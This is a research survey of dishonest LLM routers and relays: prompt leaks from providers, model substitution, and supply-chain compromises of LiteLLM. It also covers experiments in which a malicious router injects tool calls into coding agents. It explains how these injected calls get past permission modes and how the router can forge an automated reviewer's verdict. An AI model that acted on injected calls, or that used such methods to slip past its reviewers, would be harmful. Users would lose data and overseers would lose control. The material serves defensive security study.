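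### A later count of 20 relays

No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the same kind of sample. The closest study is by Wu and colleagues, who reported in November 2026 on 20 relays with English-language websites. They checked 3,332 replies for injected content and confirmed no cases.

The researchers chose routers that an individual could join without an invitation, pay for by credit card or PayPal, and start using with a deposit of no more than $15. They sent all requests from the United States. For each model at each router, they scheduled 50 requests for help with code or software installation, where a malicious package or download address would fit naturally in the answer. They repeated the requests 11 to 18 days later, and sent the same requests to the model makers' own services for comparison.

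Automated checks in the first round flagged 64 replies as suspicious. Sixteen of these came directly from the model makers, which shows how often such checks raise false alarms. Two authors examined all 64 and judged them harmless. The second round produced 43 more candidates from the relays. The reviewers agreed that 40 were harmless. They at first disagreed about the other three, which contained optional suggestions to use a well-known software library, but eventually judged those harmless too.

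No case was confirmed in 3,332 replies, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate at 0.09%, or about one reply in 1,100. Wu and colleagues caution that this limit is calculated as if every reply were an independent trial, although replies from one relay are likely to resemble each other, and that it covers only cases the checks and reviewers could recognise.

The later result is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, although it looks much more reassuring. Liu and colleagues counted routers, while the 0.09% refers to replies. The later study found no code injection by any of its 20 routers, but if one router in 50 injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The samples also come from different parts of the market. A relay that accepts PayPal and publishes its prices in English has more to lose from a complaint than an anonymous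 free service.

The tests also differed, because Wu and colleagues ran none of the returned commands and planted no secrets. Their tests would not have triggered a router that acts maliciously only during a real agent session. They therefore warn against pooling their rates with those of earlier studies, and they describe their finding as a negative result under the conditions they tested.

They did find another fault in tool calls, the part of a reply that an agent acts on. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one relay, even though the requests had explicitly forbidden them. All 30 named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared. A fifth relay returned two web search calls when the request had offered no tools. The model makers' own services returned no tool calls in either round.

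None of this was an attack. The researchers could not tell whether a relay had added the unwanted calls, the model had ignored the instruction, or a format conversion had gone wrong. The calls did not appear in the second round.

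## Tests of whether services protect prompts and deliver the model sold

Liu and colleagues planted keys to catch dishonest routers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), a later and much larger study published on 19 November, used similar bait to find out what happens to prompts after they leave the router, both at resellers and at the companies that run the models. HD Moore is chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos and created Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing computer defences.

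### How one secret per prompt helps to trace a leak

Between July and November 2026, the Dragos team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, a news account of the study, each prompt contained its own secrets, including AWS keys and web links that existed nowhere else. The keys worked but opened only empty accounts in which Amazon logged every action.

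The researchers put a different key in every prompt, so they can use a single login attempt to look up the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting in their records. If they had put the same key in a thousand prompts, they would have learned from its use that one of the thousand had leaked, but not which one.

As in the study by Liu and colleagues, when someone uses a key that was sent in a prompt, this does not show which company on the path leaked it, but comparing many prompts narrows the search. If secrets leak from prompts sent to one provider regardless of which router carries them, but not from prompts sent through the same routers to other providers, that provider is the likely source. The comparison can still point to the wrong company if the provider quietly passes requests to a subcontractor that leaks them.

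Dragos therefore also tried to map the paths. Each request contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Error messages exposed some of the intermediaries. The team traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify. If someone used a secret sent over one of those routes, that is weak evidence against any particular company.

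The method misses anyone who copies prompts without trying the secrets in them, so its counts are minimums. A login with a stolen key is hard to explain innocently, but an opened link is weaker evidence because software may open links automatically, for instance to check them for malware.

### Break-ins at three providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from at least three providers, which it has not named. The earliest break-in was in mid-July. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

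In the largest case, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, along with about 200 AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users so they could return later. They used the stolen keys to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems.

Some of these keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, rather than reading them from the machines that run the models. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but it explains well how the attacker got keys from rejected requests.

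Almost immediately after two of the three providers received secrets, someone used those secrets together from one rented server. One attacker appears to have broken into both providers, though a break-in at a supplier they both relied on would produce the same pattern.

All three providers were also serving ordinary customers, and Constantin writes that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those customers' requests too. This is an inference, since Dragos could observe only the requests it had planted. It is a strong inference for the October case, because an attacker who copied every planted request over several periods was probably not picking them out from the rest.

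These break-ins would have exposed the same secrets if the customer had connected directly to the provider, but a router can widen the exposure by spreading one agent's work over several providers. Suppose the failing test prints a database password, which every later request repeats. If the router picks a provider independently for each request and sends 5% of its traffic to a breached one, the chance that the breached provider receives the password within 40 requests is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If the router keeps the whole session with one provider, the chance is 5%.

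### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

Prompts also leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace for model access, requests go to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers who listed models cheaply and logged the prompts they received.

These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. They opened the planted links and tried the planted passwords by hand. One person in France, using a Mac on home broadband, took the passwords from two prompts and typed them one at a time into a test server's login. Automated security software does not behave like this, so this is about the strongest evidence planted secrets can provide that somebody read the prompts and tried to exploit them.

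Dragos also found a router whose operator was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator told Dragos that this had stopped. Until then, even customers who had chosen the router carefully could have had their prompts read by a stranger.

Dragos has not named the marketplace. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, notes that Dragos does not say the marketplace belongs to OpenRouter.

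### Requests marked for zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and replies after answering a request. Some routers let a customer restrict a request to providers that make this promise.

Dragos reports that, from July to October, the systems of one unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links in over half of the prompts the team sent to the laboratory's models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the marking gave no visible protection. The same happened when the prompts went through American companies that resell the laboratory's models.

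Someone posted one of the links in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so the full link must have come from a stored record. KBY Technologies infers that the person who posted it had a copy of the whole prompt, but a log containing only links would explain the post equally well.

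MiniMax, a Chinese model maker, described such a log on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had extracted and stored web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, and had automatically opened some of the addresses. MiniMax said it had since deleted the stored addresses and switched off the mechanism on the forwarding paths it had confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties, other than through the opened links. The description resembles the case Dragos reported but does not prove that MiniMax is the unnamed laboratory.

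Storing only the addresses is less serious than storing whole prompts, but it can still expose private material. Many services let users share documents through unguessable links that work for anyone who has them.

The behaviour is not confined to Chinese companies. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that a large American provider opened a secret link more than two months after receiving it in a single request to its search service.

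### What OpenRouter and the providers did next

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the removal of three providers from the platform. The company also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

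The figure of 125 includes endpoints of providers that the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so it is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December, and neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached. The statement about OpenRouter's own systems is also limited, because Dragos was testing for leaked prompts, not inspecting the router.

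OpenRouter says it is adapting the Dragos method for continuous use and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status will have to pass validation to regain it.

Three providers published notices of their own, which Cornelißen summarises as follows.

| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token in a public code project. Someone used the token to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. | Requests to three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July 2026 |
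| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests during processing. | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November 2026 |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models on to MiniMax's own service, where others may have read or stored them. | No dates given |

Phala's dates cover the late-October thefts, and Together's dates end at about the time of the earliest break-in. Dragos has not confirmed any match between these dates and the cases it describes.

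Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, gave its customers stricter advice than MiniMax's notice suggests. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, it told anyone who had used three of those models on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed. This is the safer assumption for customers, because no one outside MiniMax can check what its systems recorded.

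These replies make the Dragos study more credible, which matters because Dragos sells security products and has an interest in publicising such risks. A large router changed its list of providers because of the findings, three providers acknowledged exposures, and MiniMax confirmed that its systems opened links from requests marked ZDR.

The study cannot show how common breaches are among providers, because Dragos tested widely used services rather than a random sample. It also cannot show how often routers alter tool calls, because it examined what happens to prompts, and the thefts it found required no change to any reply.

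### How far to rely on zero data retention

A promise not to store data, if the provider keeps it, protects against thefts like the one at Together, where the thief downloaded samples that the company had stored. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts.

A zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise does not protect requests from an intruder who reads them while the provider is processing them, as happened at Phala. In two of the three break-ins that Dragos found, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR.

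The promise also binds only the company that made it. Novita's customers may have been relying on Novita's policy when the routing error sent their requests to MiniMax. A customer who uses a router has to hope that every company on the path, including those the customer doesn't know about, makes the same promise and keeps it.

Even a provider that means to keep its promise may run a security system that stores part of a request, as MiniMax said happened in its case. A customer can't easily discover this. Planted secrets can expose a provider that breaks its promise, but if they never turn up elsewhere, that doesn't prove the provider deleted anything.

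OpenRouter's settings are also easy to misread. By default, they allow providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train models on customers' prompts, but not those that only store them. Customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) have to request it separately.

ZDR is therefore useful for limiting how much old material a later break-in can expose, but it is a poor reason to send a password one would otherwise withhold.

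### Testing whether relays supply the right model

A router's customers must also trust that it uses the model they are paying for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether relays, which it calls "shadow APIs", do this. It excluded OpenRouter and other routers that disclose where they send requests, and gateways that forward a user's own key.

To find relays, the researchers examined software published with papers from two major 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 (23%) used at least one relay. The researchers then searched GitHub for the relays' addresses, which brought the total to 17 relays in the software of 187 papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the relays, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

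They then audited three popular relays, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each relay, 24 combinations in all, and compared the answers with those from the model makers' own services.

The researchers mainly used fingerprinting, in which a program called LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with a database of known models and reports the closest match. They also ran a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source, and gave the models exams in science, mathematics, medicine and law.

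The table shows the results for each relay. The first two rows are counts from the published results, and the last two give the average drop in accuracy from the official service.

| Measure | Relay A | Relay E | Relay H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models whose fingerprint matched a different model (of 8) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Comparisons in which answers differed statistically from the official ones (of 22) | 19 | 7 | 14 |
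| Loss on science and mathematics questions | 9.8 points | 2.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Loss on medical and legal questions | 17.0 points | 15.7 points | 14.8 points |

Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) failed the fingerprint check. To measure the check's error rate, the researchers set up their own services, some honest and some that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms alone do not explain the 11 failures.

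### What the mismatches mean

In four of the 11 failed checks, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a failure does not always mean that the customer received something worse. Three others involved different versions of DeepSeek's models, including two in which a customer who ordered the reasoning model apparently received the ordinary one. The remaining four look most like fraud, because the fingerprints matched much smaller models that anyone can download and run cheaply.

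Even there, the fingerprinting may have identified the wrong substitute. At relays A and E, the answers sold as GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet their scores on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, were only 2 to 8 points below those of the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform similarly to the advertised model on standard tasks. It seems more likely that LLMmap misidentified the model, or that the relays used different models for different requests, than that such a small model scored so close to GPT-5.

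Their explanation fits GPT-4o-mini better, which relay H appeared to replace with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers tested the two models directly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on graduate-level science questions and GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 3% and 14%. A customer who tried a few ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the difference.

The largest loss of accuracy occurred where the fingerprints matched the model sold, so a correct fingerprint does not guarantee work as good as the official service's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of the medical questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through each of the three relays. The researchers suspect that the relays used the real model but switched off or cut short its reasoning to save money. Because the three scores were so similar, the relays could also have shared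 a wholesaler or had the same limit on answer length.

Higher prices did not clearly bring more faithful service. Relay A charged the full official price for its doubtful GPT-5, and relay H charged 9% more than the official price for its doubtful GPT-4o-mini. Across the 24 combinations, the researchers found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive relays are more faithful, but three sellers are too few to support that conclusion. Still, their data give buyers no reason to trust a relay more because it charges more.

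The audit covers three relays chosen partly for their popularity, and its measurements are about a year old. The researchers do not claim that the results apply to the other 14 relays they identified. Relay E's much better record shows how much sellers can differ.

Substituting a weaker model can harm someone running an agent even if the relay never rewrites a tool call, because the agent acts on the weaker model's mistakes with the same permissions it had with the stronger one. The audit used examination questions and requests for harmful material, not agent sessions, so it gives no evidence that the relays inserted commands. The safety tests that a model maker publishes also may not apply to the model a relay delivers. On one method of tricking models into harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official service and about 0.67 through the relays. On another,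 GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through relay A.

Several relays now display badges stating that their models passed verification, and independent websites offer to run such checks. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass applies only to the period of the test.

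## Experiments on how coding agents respond to altered replies

The market measurements show that some routers deliver altered tool calls, but not how ordinary coding agents respond to them. In an experiment published in July 2026, Fu and colleagues connected four popular coding agents to a router they controlled and altered one reply in each session. None of the agents blocked the altered tool call in any session.

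### How the experiment worked

The four agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the open-source OpenCode. The researchers gave them three tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task comes with a snapshot of the project's code and tests that show whether a fix works.

The researchers also wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four kinds of harm: running an attacker's code, adding bugs to the project, stealing private data, and tampering with the outside software the project relies on. Of the 400 calls, 277 were to run a command, 74 to create a file, and 49 to edit one.

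Each configuration, meaning one combination of agent, settings and type of alteration, had 1,200 runs, one for every pairing of a malicious call with a task. Each run started from an identical copy of the project in its own container (an isolated environment), so damage from one run could not spread to the next.

The router altered one reply per run, at a randomly chosen point. Most runs had a limit of 25 exchanges between the agent and the router. The main measure was the share of malicious calls that the agent refused to run. A call that ran but failed for an unrelated reason would still count as unblocked, so this share doesn't measure damage.

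### Why the researchers replayed recorded sessions

A model's replies vary between runs, so a fresh session through an honest router and another through a dishonest one might have differed even without tampering. The researchers could not have told which differences the alteration caused.

They therefore first recorded one complete, ordinary session, with the router passing on every reply unchanged. To get a stable baseline, they ran the agent again and had the router answer each request with the recorded reply instead of asking the provider for a new one. In the test, the router replayed the same recording with one reply altered. The baseline and test runs were identical up to that reply, so any new command or changed file after it very likely resulted from the alteration.

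The researchers' software, called SIDEL, kept the provider's reply, the reply that the router delivered, and a record of what the agent then did.

Replaying recorded replies works well for testing whether an agent runs an altered call, but poorly for testing whether anyone would find out afterwards. After the agent runs the call, its next request normally includes the call and its result. A live model might detect a call it did not issue and warn the user or try to undo the action. A recorded reply is fixed in advance, so it cannot react.

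### Four levels of alteration

Fu and colleagues compared four ways of altering a reply, from crude to subtle:

1. The router throws away the provider's reply and sends only the malicious tool call.
2. The router keeps the provider's reply and adds the malicious tool call at the end.
3. The router inserts the malicious tool call and has the explanation rewritten to match it.
4. The router has a language model write a new reply that blends the genuine answer with the malicious call, so that no edited passage stands out.

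The levels differ mainly in how the reply would look to someone reading it. Suppose the developer from the earlier example asks the agent to fix a failing test. At the second level, the explanation accurately describes running the test but leaves out the extra step. At the third level, the explanation also describes the extra step and presents it as part of the job.

### Results when agents approve everything

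The researchers first put each agent in its most permissive auto-approve mode. They tested four agents at four levels, for a total of 16 configurations and 19,200 runs, and the agents blocked no malicious calls.

The number of runs makes this finding look stronger than it is. An agent in auto-approve mode runs any call it receives, so the outcome was almost certain in advance. The experiment did show that no other part of the four agents stopped the calls, even though the agents organise their tools and work differently.

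The crudest level succeeded every time, so the subtler levels had no advantage here. Subtlety can matter only if a person or program examines the reply before the agent acts on it. Adding an allowlist or a separate reviewer stopped between 31% and 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the level and the reviewer.

Exchanges also took longer at the subtler levels. Claude Code took an average of 15.6 seconds per exchange at the first level and 39.1 seconds at the third, and the other three agents slowed down by a similar factor. A user might notice the delay but would have little reason to suspect tampering, since models are often slow for ordinary reasons.

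In one run, the agent was fixing a false alarm in SQLFluff, a program that checks the style of database queries. It made a plan, read the relevant rule and looked at the tests. At the fourth exchange, an altered reply made it download and run an unrelated outside program. The program ran without review. To the developer, this looked like one more step in the work because it happened early in a long series of commands.

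### Why the built-in permission modes did not help

Many users don't choose the most permissive mode, so the researchers also tested six modes that restrict the agent or add an automated check.

| Agent | Most permissive mode | Other modes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Plan, Accept edits, Auto |
| Codex | Full Access | Auto |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Auto-review |
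| OpenCode | Build, with all actions allowed | Plan |

The agents blocked no malicious calls in these modes either. This finding is more informative than the first because some of the modes are meant to prevent unwanted actions. Fu and colleagues give two reasons for the result.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent should study a project and propose changes without making any. According to the researchers, Claude Code enforced this restriction only through the prompt, which told the model not to change anything. Such an instruction has no effect on a tool call that a router adds after the model has replied. The agent's own software would have had to block the call, and it did not.

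Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* states, by contrast, that Claude Code in plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan. The page is newer than the experiment, since it covers a default setting that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, so Anthropic may have strengthened plan mode in the meantime. The page may also describe what users normally experience, when the model follows its instructions. Until someone repeats the test on a current version, it would be unwise to rely on plan mode for protection against a router.

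The second reason is that a router able to alter a tool call can also alter an automated reviewer's verdict on it. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model checks actions in place of the user. The agent sends that model a request and waits for its verdict, and in the experiment these requests went through the same router as everything else. Automated review can therefore fail against a dishonest router even if it protects against a model's mistakes.

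This explanation correctly describes what a router can do, but the experiment does not fully test it. Fu and colleagues do not report how often the agents asked for a review or how often the router changed a verdict. Some agents may never have asked for a review, and some reviewers may have approved a malicious call by mistake.

Separate evidence suggests that the reviewer itself can be effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in a test without a hostile router. The two tests used different commands, so the gap between 89% and zero does not measure the router's effect, but it is consistent with the researchers' view that the problem lay in the path to the reviewer.

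Neither reason explains the result for Claude Code's "accept edits" mode. According to Anthropic, this mode lets the agent read and edit files and carry out common file operations without asking, but the agent still asks before running other commands. More than two-thirds of the malicious calls were commands. The agent should have stopped to ask about many of them, but the experiment had no person to answer. The test software may have approved these requests automatically, or the mode may have worked differently in July. If the approvals were automatic, the zero for this mode is weak evidence of how well it protects someone who reads the prompts.

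### Effects on the finished work

A user who never looks at individual commands might still become suspicious if the agent's work got worse. To find out how likely that is, the researchers compared task success with and without an alteration. They tested four different models behind the agent, but only in Claude Code's most permissive mode and only at the first level.

| Model | Fall in task success (percentage points) |
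|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.91 |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 7.27 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 7.28 |

One altered reply per session would cause about one extra failure in 110 tasks with either DeepSeek model, and about one in 14 with the other two models. Coding agents also fail for many ordinary reasons, so a user would find it hard to detect even the larger effect, and someone who checks only whether the tests pass might notice nothing.

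These drops are small because the malicious action is often unrelated to the task. The agent wastes a step, then carries on and fixes the bug. The tests for a SWE-bench task check the fix and the project's existing behaviour, not whether a password left the computer along the way.

Changing the model also did nothing to prevent the attack. The blocking rate was zero with all four.

The sessions also grew longer, by an average of 0.30 to 2.13 exchanges. This is hard to explain if every reply after the altered one came from a recording. At least part of these sessions may have used live replies, in which case the models could have seen the results of the malicious calls and mostly finished the job anyway. Fu and colleagues do not discuss whether any model commented on an action it had not requested.

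### How far the results apply

Three tasks are enough to show that agents run altered calls, but too few to estimate reliably how much task success falls. A project with stricter tests, or a bug that takes longer to fix, might give a different figure. The researchers tried each malicious call only once per task because full agent sessions are expensive. A difference of 0.91 points could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the DeepSeek models and the other two may depend on the bugs used in the tasks.

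The hand-written attacks have a similar limitation. They were balanced for comparison, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what dishonest routers send. This hardly affects the blocking rate, since an agent that checks nothing will run a realistic attack as readily as an artificial one. It matters more for the effect on finished work. Deleted project files will be noticed at once but a copied password may not be, so the average fall in success depends on the mix of attacks the researchers chose.

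Fu and colleagues conclude that altered replies are hard to detect in ordinary work. They base this on the fact that the agents raised no objection and most tasks still succeeded. They did not ask developers to read the sessions and look for the malicious step. They accept that their figures depend on the configurations they tested, and claim only that serious failures can occur in realistic work when a router can rewrite replies.

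### Whether a person would have stopped the calls

The experiment's most important omission is the cautious user who confirms each action. The researchers excluded Claude Code's ask-every-time mode because it would have brought human decisions into a test of automated behaviour. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that "no built-in mode helped" applies only to the modes in the table.

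Anthropic has published the closest available evidence on what people do when an agent asks for permission. Its research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

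Anthropic did not design this as a test of routers, but the user's situation is much the same. A person is working through routine requests when one contains a command that the model did not write. If the 13.6% figure carried over to real users, about six in seven would approve the first malicious call they saw.

The figure may be different in practice. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer on a personal computer. But the dangerous commands were easy to recognise, while a router can disguise its command and add an explanation for it. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to make automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review performs badly.

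Still, a developer who reads every command carefully could do much better than the testers' average refusal rate of 13.6%. A single refusal can also protect later sessions if it leads the developer to stop using the router.

Anthropic's figures show that full auto-approval is common, but not that most sessions run that way. This affects how widely the July experiment applies, because Fu and colleagues assume that most users let their agents run without confirmation. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Users approve 97% of the prompts they see, though most of those are probably for harmless commands.

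In August, after the experiment, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic lists manual confirmation as the default for people who use an API key from its developer console. The change may therefore have little effect on people who use a router, since they usually have a key from the router's operator instead of a subscription. Those who switch to auto mode would depend on a reviewer whose verdict passes through the router.

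### Earlier tests on four agent frameworks

Three months before this experiment, Liu and colleagues, who also surveyed the market, tested agents with a malicious router they had built for research. The router, called Mine, could carry out all four of their classes of attack. They tried it on the agent frameworks Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw.

In the experiments reported in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers sent 1,000 requests through each of four frameworks for each class of attack. The altered tool call arrived in a valid form every time when Mine changed an ordinary call, and 99.6% of the time when it swapped the name of a software package. None of the frameworks checked whether the reply matched what the model had produced.

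The other two classes of attack depend less on the agent, because conditional attacks alter replies in the same ways and stealing secrets leaves the reply unchanged.

The tests on the four frameworks showed that the agents could accept the altered calls, but the percentages are not rates of successful attack. The researchers call them compatibility measurements and point out that a permission prompt or a sandbox might still stop the action. Help Net Security did not make this distinction when it reported that an altered call keeps a valid format "so the system accepts and runs the modified command."

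### Comparing the two designs

The July experiment gave the agents real projects to work on and tested whether they refused the altered call, a question the April tests had left open.

| | April tests | July experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw | Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Cursor |
| Size | 1,000 requests per attack class on each agent | 1,200 runs per configuration |
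| Measure | Whether the altered call arrived in a valid form | Whether the agent blocked the call before running it |
| Result | 100% valid for altered calls, 99.6% for swapped packages | 0% blocked |
| Effect on the user's task | Not measured | Success fell by 0.91 to 7.28 points |

Three of the agents appear in both studies. For these, the April tests show that an altered call reaches the agent in a usable form, and the July experiment shows that the agent then does not block it, at least when no person is involved. Only the July result is available for Cursor. For OpenClaw, there is evidence that altered calls arrive intact, but no test of whether the agent would run them.

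Liu and colleagues treated package swapping as a separate attack and showed that it was almost as compatible as ordinary alteration. Fu and colleagues included attacks on software dependencies among their 400 calls, but reported one blocking rate for the whole set. That rate was zero in the modes they tested, so no kind of attack was blocked more often than another.

The two laboratory studies concern what happens to a customer of a dishonest router. They leave little doubt that an agent in auto-approve mode will run the altered call. Both teams built the router themselves, so neither study is evidence of how common such routers are.

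## Reported compromises of gateways and agent software

A user's traffic can pass through a hostile router even if the user never picked one from a marketplace. Attackers have inserted malicious code into gateway software that companies install themselves, and have broken into gateways whose owners left them open to the internet. An agent's settings can also send its traffic to a stranger's server. Most published accounts of such cases come from the software's makers, who have a reputation to protect, or from security companies, which have products to sell.

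### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions appear to have contained a program that searched the computer for credentials, including cloud keys, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. The program encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else.

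A gateway is a valuable target for such a program because it holds keys for every provider its organisation uses. A developer who followed instructions and connected only to the company's own gateway could still have depended on a server that was leaking its secrets.

This was a real attack, not a demonstration. The company FutureSearch says it was the first to report the packages to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware could spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that run an organisation's software together.

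LiteLLM suspects that the attacker got in through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically on its own code. Stolen credentials let the attacker upload packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public source code, so a company could not have detected the attack by reviewing that code before installing the package.

LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) gives about five hours. The first figure probably measures the time until the packages were quarantined, and the second the time until they were deleted. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that PyPI and their team had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, a little over five hours after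 the first upload. In its advice to users, LiteLLM treats the whole period as risky as a precaution.

Some people were at risk without having chosen LiteLLM, because other software, including some agent frameworks, installs it automatically as a dependency. Airia reports that more than 600 public GitHub projects would have accepted the newest version of LiteLLM. These projects could have received the malware, but the figure doesn't show how many did. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, which specifies exact package versions.

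LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the machine. It also replaced its own maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant security team to investigate, and on 30 March published a clean version, 1.83.0, through a rebuilt release system. LiteLLM gives no count of stolen credentials. The malware's purpose was theft, and neither LiteLLM nor Airia says it changed a model's replies.

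### A second LiteLLM compromise in October

Seven months later, another attacker got malware into a LiteLLM release. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a configuration file that the company accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool that LiteLLM used for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key.

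In October, someone used that key to obtain an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours.

Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since such counts include repeat downloads. The evidence of actual harm is better than in March. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models the accounts could use. Such access has obvious resale value in the relay market, though the tests alone don't prove that the attacker meant to sell it.

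One of the two LiteLLM attacks began with a scanner, and the other with a key that nobody had revoked. In both, attackers published malicious code under LiteLLM's real name on the usual registry. An organisation that runs its own gateway still has to trust the people who write and publish the software.

### Break-ins at gateways already in use

Attackers can also target a gateway that is already running. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported in September that Wiz had scanned roughly 3,000 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default administrator key or required no key. The Hacker News (2026) gives the exact figures as 294 of 3,074. The share among all LiteLLM installations is probably smaller, because the scan covered only gateways open to the internet. The scan also did not show how many attackers had entered the vulnerable gateways.

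Wiz researchers used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code and found two flaws. The first let anyone open a session without a valid credential, and the second let a logged-in user run programs with full control of the server. The researchers confirmed that the first flaw affected hundreds of gateways on the internet. During 90 days of observation, Wiz also saw attackers exploit it on decoy gateways. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

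At least one break-in involved a working server. On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace noticed a LiteLLM gateway on Amazon's cloud contacting known cryptocurrency-mining services. According to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026), the server passed requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and had downloaded a common mining program. Darktrace detected the activity through a monitoring service it sells.

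The reported harm was stolen computing time, which was minor compared with what the intruder could have done from a machine that handled an organisation's prompts and replies. Many attackers probably scan for any badly protected server and use it for whatever they already had planned.

In August, Microsoft (2026) reported that its recent investigations had found activity against three kinds of AI systems, one of them a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft says such systems attract this activity because they bring together credentials, data and permission to run programs.

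### The searches for keys that Amazon recorded

Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, published the most detailed account of the attackers' activity on 13 November 2026. It describes criminals who used AI agents to find gateways and steal the provider keys stored in them. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program that tests computer defences automatically.

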